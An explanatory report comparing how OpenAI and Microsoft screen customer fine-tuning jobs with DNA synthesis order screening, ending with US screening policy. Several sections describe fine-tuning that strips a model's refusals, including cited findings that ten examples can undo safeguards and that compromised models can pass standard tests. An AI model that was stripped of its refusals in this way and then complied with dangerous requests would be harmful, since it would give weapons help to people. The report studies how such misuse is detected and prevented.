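# Screening customer fine-tuning jobs for misuse, with lessons from DNA synthesis screening

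## What fine-tuning services and DNA suppliers have to screen

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. Several companies that host large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sell fine-tuning as a service. These companies are model providers, and each customer order is a fine-tuning job, which consists of a file of training examples, a base model, and the resulting fine-tuned model. DNA synthesis means making DNA from a written sequence, without needing the organism the sequence came from. DNA suppliers make DNA, and the related molecule RNA, to order.

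Customers of fine-tuning services and DNA suppliers design the product themselves, so the company learns what it will make only when the order arrives, and occasionally the product could be dangerous. DNA suppliers faced this problem first. Williams and Kane (2023), in *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, recount that journalists from *The Guardian* had a piece of smallpox DNA sent to a residential address in 2006. In 2009 suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol, and in 2010 the US health department published voluntary guidance. Model providers faced the problem much later. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) noted that AI companies were then opening fine-tuning to more customers, and that a provider running the training itself could filter the data. How much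 of the DNA suppliers' experience transfers to fine-tuning is unsettled. A provider has to decide whether reading the customer's examples is enough or whether it should also test the fine-tuned model.

### How a fine-tuning job runs

Microsoft gives example training lines for an assistant that answers Xbox customers' questions. Each line is a short sample conversation with an instruction (be friendly and concise, keep to Xbox), a customer's question, and the answer the company wants the assistant to give. In one, the customer asks whether Xbox is better than PlayStation. The assistant declines to give an opinion and asks whether the customer has a problem with their Xbox.

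The company collects these conversations in a file, uploads it and picks a base model. OpenAI requires at least ten examples and recommends starting with 50, according to its customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*. Microsoft has the same minimum but advises using hundreds or thousands, saying that ten will not noticeably change a model's answers. The provider then runs the training on its own computers. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that its answers come closer to the examples. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes the method as "learn by example". Training takes minutes to hours, depending on the model and the size of the file.

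The customer gets access to the fine-tuned model, while the provider keeps the weights. The console company's website sends each question to the provider's servers, which run the model and send back an answer. Microsoft hosts the models in its own data centres and reserves each fine-tuned model for the customer whose data produced it, so only Microsoft, that customer and the customer's users can notice if something goes wrong. If a model's weights can be downloaded, anyone can fine-tune them at home, and no provider sees the job.

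A provider can screen a fine-tuning job at two points before anyone uses the resulting model. It can inspect the customer's examples before or during training, and it can test how the finished model behaves. Microsoft does both, and OpenAI blocks a fine-tuned model that fails too many of its safety tests.

OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of products it is retiring, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, so screening decisions made this year will matter for some time after the last job.

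### How a DNA order runs

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides, each written as a letter. A customer who wants a gene for a fluorescent protein, a common laboratory marker, submits the string of letters and the supplier builds the molecule. Suppliers measure an order's length in nucleotides. Delivery takes 24 hours for short pieces in many parts of the world and about a week for gene-length ones, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), from EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists.

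Suppliers screen orders before manufacture. As *CRC-Screen* (2026) describes the process, the supplier receives a sequence and details of the customer. Software compares the sequence with curated lists of pathogen and toxin sequences, staff review whatever it flags, and the supplier sometimes asks the customer for a further declaration. The consortium's protocol uses a rule that Williams and Kane call "best match". The software finds the known sequence that most resembles the order, and if that sequence belongs to a harmful pathogen, the company's own specialists review the order. The software is searching for sequences of concern. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, defines these as stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.

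An order that matches can still be legitimate, because vaccine developers and diagnostic laboratories order such sequences for good reasons. The supplier also has to verify the customer by establishing who they are and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department, lists evidence that can help, such as an institutional affiliation, a named biosafety officer, past publications or a grant number. Once satisfied, the supplier makes and ships the material.

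*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), makes the fullest case for putting controls on DNA synthesis rather than elsewhere in biology. IFP, a think tank that campaigns for mandatory screening, worked with research partners to compare more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising. Almost every route to engineering a pandemic pathogen needs synthetic DNA. A DNA order also shows who is buying and exactly what, while a pipette order reveals almost nothing about the buyer's intentions. Gene-length DNA is hard to make well, so only about 200 companies worldwide supply it.

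That argument assumes that most suppliers screen and that customers cannot make gene-length DNA themselves. In IFP's own modelling, screening by a minority of suppliers achieved very little, and the benefit rose quickly only once more than half took part. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* expects the benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory, to become more capable and easier to obtain. Model providers already face the equivalent problem, because customers can download models and fine-tune them themselves.

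### The harm each company is trying to prevent

Providers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning can undo that training. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) worry that a customer could upload a file designed to weaken the safeguards, get back a model that no longer refuses, and ask it for things the original would have withheld, including instructions for making weapons. They cite an experiment in which ten examples were enough to undo the safeguards, which conflicts with Microsoft's advice that ten will hardly change anything.

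DNA suppliers that screen orders are looking for physical material that could be used to build a pathogen or toxin, or to give a harmless microbe a dangerous trait. Building the poliovirus genome from scratch cost researchers $300,000 in 2002, and IFP puts the price of the equivalent DNA today at under $1,000. IFP also reports that there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon, which partly explains why some suppliers don't screen.

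A scientist who orders a harmless gene receives a harmless gene, but a customer with no ill intent can weaken a model's safeguards through ordinary fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for how well safeguards survive modification, cites several studies in which this happened. The console company could upload only polite answers about Xbox and end up with an assistant that refuses less than it should. Customer verification would not prevent this, because the company is who it claims to be.

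### Two numbers for judging a check

A check's detection rate is the share of harmful jobs or orders it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless ones it flags. Neither rate means much alone, because a check that flags everything has a perfect detection rate but would leave the business unable to operate.

Most checks produce a score, and the screener has to choose a cut-off. Egler and colleagues built an AI auditor that rates each fine-tuning job's risk from 0 to 10. A lower cut-off catches more harmful jobs but also stops more innocent customers. DNA suppliers face the same choice when they decide how close a match must be before they flag an order. *Is that DNA dangerous*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that an over-sensitive database would flag more orders than companies could review in detail, and adds that many regulated toxins have beneficial uses.

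Both rates also depend on what counts as harmful. Suppose a supplier's software flags a vaccine laboratory's order for a real pathogen sequence. The software has identified the sequence correctly, but the order is harmless. The flag is a false positive if the software is meant to judge the order's purpose, but not if it is meant to judge only the sequence. Similarly, in fine-tuning, Egler and colleagues attribute some of their auditor's errors to innocent jobs in which it found real weaknesses that the customer hadn't intended. Two published false positive rates may therefore not be comparable if the studies treated such cases differently.

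### The two processes side by side

Other authors have already discussed DNA suppliers and AI companies together. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) lists customer checks for biological AI tools and screening of DNA orders among its most promising measures. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) opens its discussion of AI safeguards with DNA suppliers' screening of customers. The closest precedent is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which cites the checks on gene synthesis customers as a model for vetting users of powerful AI and includes limits on fine-tuning access among its measures. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats AI safeguards and DNA screening as two places to block the same path to a weapon. The table below makes the comparison at the level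 of a single order, and its pairings do not come from any of these works.

| | Fine-tuning job | DNA order |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The holder of an account with the model provider | A researcher, institution or company with, ideally, a documented use for the material |
| Order | A file of training examples and a choice of base model | A sequence of nucleotides and the customer's details |
| List of hazards | Broad categories of harmful content or behaviour, such as violence or illicit advice | Databases of sequences from known pathogens and toxins |
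| Divided order | A file that is harmful as a whole although each example looks harmless | A hazardous sequence in parts, none of which looks hazardous to the company that receives it |
| Finished product | A model on the provider's servers, which the provider can question before release and withdraw afterwards | Physical material, beyond the supplier's reach once shipped |
| Later audit | A review of past jobs and of how customers used the models; Microsoft logs only the verdict of its safety test | A review of past sales; the US policy of November 2026 requires certified suppliers to keep records for at least eight years (NTI) |

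The analogy is weakest in the row on divided orders. A DNA supplier that receives one part of a split order may never see the rest, because it went to a competitor. A model provider has the entire file but must work out how the examples will affect the model in combination. Sharing records with other companies is an obvious remedy for split DNA orders, but it would not help a model provider predict that combined effect.

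A deeper difference is that DNA suppliers can compare an order letter by letter with sequences already known to be dangerous, while fine-tuning services have no such reference collection for training examples. The effect of those examples on a model is also hard to predict from reading them. Two of the training sets that Egler and colleagues used consist of insecure computer code, and a reviewer reading them line by line would see much the same flaws in both. Training on one makes models malicious on subjects unrelated to programming, but training on the other, which presents the code as teaching material, does not.

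This advantage of DNA screening shrinks as orders become less like the known hazards. Matching relies on up-to-date databases, as Asimov Press points out, and *CRC-Screen* notes that proteins designed by AI can keep a dangerous function without resembling anything on the lists. Biologists also can't yet predict what an unfamiliar sequence will do inside an unfamiliar organism. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) concludes from this that controls on biological AI tools should rely less on inspecting content and more on verifying and monitoring users. A DNA supplier can still reliably stop a long list of known hazards, but it is about as badly placed as a model provider to screen a truly novel sequence.

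A fine-tuned model is easier to test for danger than a finished piece of DNA. Before giving the customer access, a provider can put dangerous requests to both the fine-tuned model and the original and compare their answers. A DNA supplier can confirm that the tube contains the sequence ordered, but finding out what an unknown sequence does would mean putting it into a living cell, which is the experiment that screening is meant to prevent. Questioning a model hurts nobody, even if the answer is bad, but it can miss problems. When Egler and colleagues put a standard set of harmful requests to models they knew to be compromised, several looked fairly safe. Their auditor did better when it could read the training file first and choose its questions accordingly.

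## How OpenAI and Microsoft check fine-tuning jobs

Microsoft and OpenAI both inspect the customer's training file, then test the finished model by prompting it before the customer can use it. How well these tests work is therefore a more open question than whether providers should run them. Microsoft's published account describes the steps more clearly than OpenAI's, but OpenAI's is clearer about what its test covers. Neither account includes a detection rate or a false positive rate.

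### Microsoft's procedure

The steps come from an undated Microsoft help page, *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. The page was probably written before April 2025, because it covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 but not GPT-4.1, which came out that month and which Microsoft's customers can also fine-tune. Some details may have changed since. Microsoft does still test models before release. In the May 2026 version of its customer guide, *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, Microsoft says that customers who pause a job can use the partly trained model only after safety evaluations are complete.

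Before training, Microsoft first uses software to search the customer's file for harmful content in four categories: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. The job fails if the software finds content above a severity level set by Microsoft. The customer isn't charged, and gets a message that names the categories and asks them to fix the data and try again. The console company's polite answers about Xbox should pass. Real support logs from a games company might need some cleaning first, because players often write about killing things in games.

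If the file passes, Microsoft trains the model and then tests it before the customer can deploy it. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and checks for harmful answers in the same four categories, using risk and safety measurements built into Azure, its cloud service. It tests the original models the same way.

Microsoft also sells safety evaluations to customers who want to test their own applications. According to Microsoft, a GPT-4o model fine-tuned for the task sends the application prompts meant to draw out bad answers, and another GPT-4o model rates the content risk of each result as very low, low, medium or high. The simulated conversations Microsoft uses to test fine-tuned models probably work in much the same way, though its help page does not go into that much detail.

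Microsoft blocks deployment of a fine-tuned model if its harmful answers exceed an "acceptable rate", so one harmful answer does not necessarily block a model. Microsoft does not publish that rate or how severe an answer must be to count as harmful, and customers cannot change either threshold. If a model fails, Microsoft tells the customer which categories of harm were responsible, and the customer can revise the training data and resubmit. Microsoft does not charge for the failed training run, which may have taken hours of computing.

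Microsoft runs the evaluations in a private workspace for each customer, in the same geographical area as the customer's other Azure resources. It does not store training data for the evaluations, and the only result it keeps is whether the model was deployable. This suits customers with confidential data, such as hospitals and banks, but the record doesn't show whether a model passed comfortably or narrowly. Microsoft still hosts the model, so it could test the model with new questions if the original test turned out to be weak.

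### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI was already inspecting training files when it opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023. CIO Dive reported at the time that customers' data would pass through OpenAI's Moderation API, an automated classifier for harmful content, and a second moderation system that used GPT-4. OpenAI wanted to catch unsafe training data and preserve the original model's safety features.

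The best public evidence of how the file check works today is an OpenAI error message that a customer quoted in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on the company's forum. According to the message, OpenAI may have rejected the file because it contains too many examples that violate the company's usage policies, or because it "attempts to create model outputs" that would violate them. The customer can't tell from the message which ground applied. "Too many" implies that OpenAI tolerates a few bad examples. The second ground concerns the file's effect on the model, which is harder to judge than whether a given line is offensive.

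OpenAI also screens files for reinforcement fine-tuning. In this method, the customer supplies questions and a grader, a program that scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that automated screening begins when the customer starts a job, not when they upload the file, and that a file that has passed can be reused without delay. OpenAI screens the customer's test file too. What the model learns depends as much on the grader as on the questions, so even a careful reading of the file gives only a partial idea of the result, which is a good reason to test the model after training.

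Once an ordinary fine-tuning job finishes, OpenAI assesses the model in 13 categories, each with its own pass threshold. If too many evaluated examples fail in any one category, OpenAI blocks the model. The customer gets a message listing the failed categories and can look up the results in the job's record. OpenAI suggests that the customer add training data in those areas, and refers the customer to the rules and examples in its Model Spec, a document setting out how its models should behave. It also advises customers to run their own tests, because its categories may not cover everything that matters for a particular use.

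OpenAI keeps checking fine-tuned models after they pass the test. *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) says that the company continuously runs automated safety evaluations on these models and monitors how people use them. If OpenAI improves its test, it can apply the new version to models that passed the old one.

### What the categories cover

Eight of OpenAI's 13 categories fit under Microsoft's four headings, and the other five fall outside them. The table below groups the categories by subject, so OpenAI and Microsoft may define categories in the same row differently.

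| Subject | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | Violence | Violence; threatening harassment |
| Sexual content | Sexual | Sexual; sexual content involving minors |
| Hate | Hate and fairness | Hate; threatening hate |
| Self-harm | Self-harm | Self-harm instructions; self-harm intent |
| Crime | No separate category | Illicit |
| Advice | No separate category | Advice that violates OpenAI's policies |
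| Ideology | No separate category | Propaganda |
| Data | No separate category | Sensitive data; highly sensitive data |

Some of OpenAI's definitions are odd for a test of a model. "Self-harm intent" covers a speaker who is engaging in self-harm or intends to, which fits a worrying message from a person better than a model's output. The definition of hate excludes abuse of groups such as chess players because that counts as harassment, but the only harassment category on the list requires a threat of violence or serious harm. Insulting chess players without threatening them therefore seems to fall into no category. This gap hardly matters for public safety, but the definitions suggest that OpenAI adapted a list designed for moderating messages instead of starting from the ways fine-tuning can go wrong.

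Neither company names a category for biological, chemical or cyber misuse, which is the most important omission here. The closest category on OpenAI's list is "illicit", which covers advice or instruction on committing illicit acts, such as "how to shoplift". Instructions for breaking into a computer or making a toxin would presumably count, and they might also count as advice that violates OpenAI's policies. But OpenAI does not publish its questions, which could all be about theft and drugs even if the category includes biological weapons in principle.

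Microsoft's four categories fit these risks less well. Violence is the closest, but a laboratory protocol can be dangerous without containing any violent language. Yet Microsoft does measure knowledge of dangerous subjects elsewhere. Its safety leaderboards, which help customers choose among models, use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark to test models' knowledge of biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. A higher score indicates more potentially dangerous knowledge.

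Running WMDP before and after fine-tuning could show that a model had learned dangerous material from the customer's file. It would be much less useful for detecting a model that had only stopped refusing dangerous requests, because that model may have gained no new knowledge. To detect that change, the provider has to send the model dangerous requests and check whether it complies.

The broad categories still give some indirect protection. If fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals on all subjects, the damage should appear in its answers about violence or self-harm, even if nobody asks about pathogens. The usefulness of the published tests therefore depends heavily on how often fine-tuning weakens refusals generally rather than on one subject.

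### Customers' complaints

Customers have complained that the checks reject harmless files. Their posts are anecdotal and can't show how often this happens, but they give an idea of what a rejection is like.

The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* tried to fine-tune GPT-4.1, two smaller versions of it and the GPT-4o models, and OpenAI rejected the file every time. The same file had worked with GPT-3.5. The customer had also run every entry through OpenAI's public moderation model, with the cut-off set at 0.001 so that it would flag almost anything, and it flagged nothing. If the customer described this correctly, the check on fine-tuning files covers something that the public model doesn't measure, and customers cannot use that model to predict whether a file will pass. The post does not include the file, so readers have only the customer's word that it was harmless. Someone else in the thread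 complained of spending time and money on a dataset "only to have the same data set blocked a month later".

In another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer was fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini to turn requests for data analysis into lists of steps, a task that seems harmless. After training, the model failed OpenAI's safety test. The customer then retrained on an older dataset that had previously produced a passing model, using the same settings, and this time the result failed too. Someone who writes about OpenAI in the third person replied that OpenAI had "rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again" and advised waiting a day or two before retrying a rejected job. That suggests a fault on OpenAI's side, but the reply does not explain what had gone wrong or how many customers it had affected.

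Chance alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose a provider asks a model 100 questions in one category and blocks it if six or more answers are bad. A model that answers badly 5% of the time will fail that test about 38% of the time. Retraining also adds some variation. Microsoft warns customers that repeating a job with the same settings should give the same result but in rare cases might not. A model that has to clear 13 thresholds is also more likely to fail at least one by chance. A provider could reduce the problem by asking more questions whenever a result is close to the threshold.

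*RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes a different problem, in which a job failed Microsoft's responsible AI (RAI) checks because of violent content. Ayala's organisation was building a classifier, a model that sorts material into categories, and she wrote that the flagged examples were essential to it. The error message gave a count of 70 for violence and was meant to point to sample lines, which is more detail than Microsoft's help page promises. The organisation could not use that detail, because deleting the violent examples would have defeated the purpose of the job.

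Ayala's organisation had Microsoft's approval to modify the content filters on deployed models. She asked whether it could also have the training check adjusted, but nobody in the thread answered. According to Microsoft's help page, customers cannot modify the thresholds for fine-tuning, and approval to change other filters does not affect those thresholds.

A DNA supplier could verify a customer like Ayala and then fill the order, but she was told to fix her data. Automatic rejection takes little work and treats everyone alike, but it leaves no way to approve a customer with a good reason to use alarming material.

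Even a good check would generate a steady supply of forum complaints like these. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, ten of them harmful, and its check stops nine of the ten but also 1% of the harmless jobs, or about 100. The customers behind those 100 may well complain on a forum, while those behind the nine harmful jobs will presumably keep quiet. The complaints are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI and Microsoft have set their thresholds too strictly, and better evidence that the companies explain rejections badly.

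### Judging the tests

A pass is stronger evidence of safety when the test includes more requests. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 200 requests of some kind, a test with 50 such requests will produce no dangerous answers about 78% of the time. With 500 requests, that falls to about 8%. OpenAI and Microsoft describe the categories they test but not the number of requests in each, so outsiders cannot tell whether a pass rules out rare failures or only frequent ones.

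OpenAI and Microsoft both describe thresholds fixed in advance, which can also miss a large increase in bad answers. Suppose the threshold is one bad answer in 20. If the original model gives one in 1,000 and the console company's fine-tuned version gives one in 50, the new model passes even though it gives bad answers 20 times as often as the original. Comparing each fine-tuned model with its original would expose that change. It would make sense to keep a fixed threshold as well, since it prevents a provider from releasing a bad model on the ground that the original was nearly as bad.

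In the published procedures, inspection of the file decides whether training goes ahead, and the later test covers the same categories for every customer. A provider could also use the inspection to choose extra questions for that test, an approach that helped the auditor that Egler and colleagues built. If a file contains a lot of chemistry, the provider could ask the trained model about dangerous chemistry, even if nothing in the file was bad enough to reject. Most customers would notice only a slightly longer wait.

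The answers then need marking. Microsoft's evaluation product for applications uses a GPT-4o model for this. A model from 2024 can recognise a slur or a graphic description of violence fairly easily, but judging whether a technical answer about a virus would help somebody build a weapon is harder. Extending these tests to biology would require better marking as well as a longer list of categories, because adding biological questions would achieve little if the marker couldn't tell a correct answer from a wrong one that sounds confident.

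Keeping the questions secret is reasonable, because a model can do well on published questions without being safe in general. The same reasoning applies, less strongly, to exact thresholds. Withholding error rates is much harder to justify. OpenAI or Microsoft could report how many deliberately harmful test jobs their checks caught, and how many ordinary jobs they stopped by mistake, without revealing any of the questions. Customers would then know whether unexplained rejections were rare or common, and outsiders could judge whether the test was worth having.

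### OpenAI leaves, Microsoft stays

OpenAI is leaving the fine-tuning business before any such figures have settled the matter. It announced the wind-down in May 2026 and will stop accepting new self-serve jobs on January 6, 2027.

OpenAI gave commercial and technical reasons for shutting down self-serve fine-tuning. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email to developers in which OpenAI argued that newer models follow instructions and formats much better than older ones, and that writing a good prompt is now cheaper and faster than training. As a result, OpenAI wrote, "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The quoted passages don't mention misuse or safety. Sawers writes for Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents and so benefits if customers move away from fine-tuning, but the quotations are OpenAI's own words. In *OpenAI is winding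 down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a forum thread about the decision, one customer guessed that OpenAI was short of computing power.

By the time OpenAI announced the wind-down, customers could fine-tune only older models. OpenAI lists GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano for ordinary fine-tuning, and o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. According to its list of retirements as of August, OpenAI had scheduled GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and all their fine-tuned versions in April, before the announcement, to shut down on October 23, 2026, leaving only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

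OpenAI will shut down those two models on January 14, 2027, along with GPT-4o, and fine-tuned versions will stop working the same day. A customer who trains a model just before the January 6 deadline will have little more than a week to use it, unless OpenAI provides dedicated capacity for longer, as it does in some cases. The recommended replacement is GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI doesn't let customers fine-tune.

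Microsoft still offers fine-tuning for the same OpenAI models. In February 2026, a Microsoft employee wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) that hundreds of customers were using fine-tuned versions of those two models, and that from April only Microsoft would offer to fine-tune them. By June, Microsoft had extended the dates again. Existing customers can train GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until at least April 2027 and use the fine-tuned models until October 2027. New customers could train them only until the original models retired, which Microsoft had scheduled for October 2026.

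In May 2026, Microsoft announced restricted-access reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5, which is not on OpenAI's own fine-tuning list. Microsoft's customers can also fine-tune several downloadable models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, which anyone can fine-tune on their own computers. Microsoft was still selling fine-tuning at the end of October, when its *AI on Azure* compared the service with the company's other training services.

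Sawers reported in May that businesses could also still fine-tune Google's Gemini models through Google's cloud service, and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's. For GPT-4.1, however, Microsoft's checks will be the ones that matter after mid-January. Microsoft's published list has four categories, while OpenAI's has 13.

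## The United States rules on DNA synthesis screening

OpenAI and Microsoft set their own standards for checking fine-tuning jobs, and American DNA suppliers have largely done the same for orders. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that will soon change this for part of the DNA market, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6 (nucleic acids are DNA and RNA). Under it, a government agency will check that screening works, and federally funded researchers will have to buy from approved suppliers or risk losing their funding.

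### Seventeen years of voluntary screening

According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), a federal advisory board on biosecurity proposed in December 2006 that the government set common screening standards and tie federal research funding to the use of suppliers that met them. A government working group that convened the next year preferred voluntary guidelines, because officials could update them more easily than a law and would not need to create a regulator.

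Suppliers argued over how much screening they could afford. In 2009 a group founded by German firms was finishing a code of conduct under which software compared each order with a public database and experts judged the closest match. Expert time was expensive, and the price of DNA was falling. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, then proposed a cheaper method in which software would compare orders with a prepared list, without expert review. Critics said this was worse than what many firms already did, and the two companies withdrew the plan within months. That November they joined three other firms in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol kept expert review.

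So the stricter method prevailed without any law requiring it. But the protocol bound only the consortium's members, and a company that found it too expensive could choose not to join.

In October 2010 HHS, the US health department, published voluntary guidance for sellers of double-stranded DNA, the form in which suppliers usually sell whole genes. HHS asked them to verify customers' identities, to detect dangerous sequences as short as 200 nucleotides even inside a longer order, and to contact the FBI about concerns they couldn't resolve. Some commenters had called the 200-nucleotide figure arbitrary. HHS agreed but kept it as the detection standard. Others had asked the government to supply a database of dangerous sequences. HHS declined because it saw no objective way to decide which sequences to include beyond those from organisms the law already regulated.

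Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, welcomed the guidance at the time and argued against anything stricter. Some evidence supported her view. According to Epstein and colleagues, a 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that suppliers were widely following the guidance even though it was voluntary. The report also noted that federal grantees and contractors made up a very large share of American customers for double-stranded DNA. A government requirement that they buy from compliant suppliers would give suppliers a strong reason to comply.

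HHS revised the guidance in October 2023. The revision lowered the detection standard from 200 nucleotides to 50 and extended the guidance to RNA, single-stranded DNA, and harmful sequences from unregulated organisms. It also covered resellers, makers of benchtop synthesisers, and the researchers who use the material. The guidance was still voluntary, and HHS (2023) described its purpose as encouraging best practices.

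By then screening was common but uneven. Epstein and colleagues cite interviews with 18 companies, published in 2024, which found that companies differed in how sensitive their screening was and how they monitored it. The interviewers blamed the lack of standardised oversight.

### A framework that relied on suppliers' word

The first attempt at a binding rule came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on artificial intelligence. It directed the White House science office to write a screening framework and the agencies that fund research to make following it a condition of their grants. The office published the framework in 2024. From April 26, 2025, federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that followed it.

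Suppliers declared their own compliance with the framework. *Customers* (2025), a guide for buyers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, lists checking the supplier's website for this declaration as one way to meet the requirement. For firmer checks, the executive order had told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write specifications and methods for judging conformity, and the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests. Neither agency had delivered these when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

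The framework remained in place a few months longer. On May 5, 2025, nine days after the purchasing rule was due to start, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research. The order gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. It also called for a strategy, due that November, to extend screening to research without federal funding.

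Replacing the 2024 framework took 18 months. In June 2026, Epstein and colleagues reported that American researchers were unsure which rules applied to them. Some thought the voluntary 2023 guidance applied again because the 2024 framework was no longer in effect, while others believed the framework had already cancelled that guidance. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the official page on the subject, said only that a new framework would follow.

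### What NSTM-6 requires

NSTM-6 applies directly to buyers. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, whether directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesisers from what the policy calls an Adherent Supplier. Suppliers have to follow the policy only if they want to sell to these buyers.

To become an Adherent Supplier, a company must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a screener that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, adds that manufacturers and resellers can meet the requirements jointly, so a reseller may not need to repeat the manufacturer's work. HHS, working with the Department of Agriculture, will publish the list of Adherent Suppliers.

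For example, a university biologist with a federal grant might order a gene for a fluorescent protein from a company on the public list. The company verifies her identity and sends the sequence to its screener, which finds nothing dangerous, so the company makes the gene. Little has changed for her, except that her university may no longer let her use a cheap supplier that isn't listed. A biologist at a start-up with private investors can still buy from any supplier.

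The main change from 2024 is that NIST will judge the screening. It will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and run red-team tests on both screeners and suppliers. These tests are authorised attempts to find out whether a safeguard fails. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*.

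| Measure | Legal force | Shortest sequence to catch | Who judges compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS guidance, 2010 | Voluntary | 200 nucleotides | The supplier |
| HHS guidance, 2023 | Voluntary | 50 nucleotides | The supplier |
| White House framework, 2024 | Condition of federal research funding, withdrawn in May 2025 | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | The supplier, by public declaration |
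| NSTM-6, 2026 | Condition of federal research funding | 50 nucleotides | NIST, by verifying screeners and testing suppliers |

HHS had already recommended the new policy's 50-nucleotide threshold in 2023, and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives October 13, 2026, as the date the threshold would have taken effect under the 2024 framework. That was about three weeks before the White House published the new policy.

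The government will phase in the requirements over 340 days, so the last stage falls on about October 11, 2027. Before then, NIST needs standards so that it can verify a screener, suppliers need a verified screener so that they can qualify, and buyers need a reasonable choice of qualified suppliers before anyone can fairly punish them for buying elsewhere.

The penalties apply to recipients of federal funding. According to NTI, violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The policy also ties compliance to payment under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, so an institution that takes grant money while falsely claiming to comply could face a fraud case. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities will probably respond by blocking unlisted suppliers in their purchasing systems,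 which would change what individual biologists buy more than fear of prosecution would.

### What the policy leaves out

The policy's most serious weakness is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. *A risk-based framework* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The policy would also miss some of the people most worth checking, since someone planning an attack doesn't need a federal grant.

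Epstein and colleagues describe a view that screening requirements are largely for show, because institutions already oversee research under the conditions of federal grants. If that is right, NSTM-6 adds a check on the buyers who already have the most supervision and omits those who may have none.

A rule for federal grantees can affect what suppliers do for everyone. A company that has paid for a verified screener may find it simpler to screen all its orders than to sort customers by their source of funding. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, a prominent advocate of screening, hopes that suppliers will do this. Under the policy, agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders". NTI dismisses this as an aspiration with no enforcement. The effect could still be large on suppliers that serve both grantees and private customers, given how many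 of their customers hold federal grants, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to change.

Gronvall, now more concerned about the limits of screening than about its burden, notes that the policy has force only in the United States. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, are more optimistic. They estimate that American customers account for 30–40% of worldwide spending on synthetic DNA, and argue that foreign suppliers will adopt American standards to keep them. Large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have already joined the industry consortium and attested to screening. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders, but their estimate is for rules that cover the entire American market, and NSTM-6 does not.

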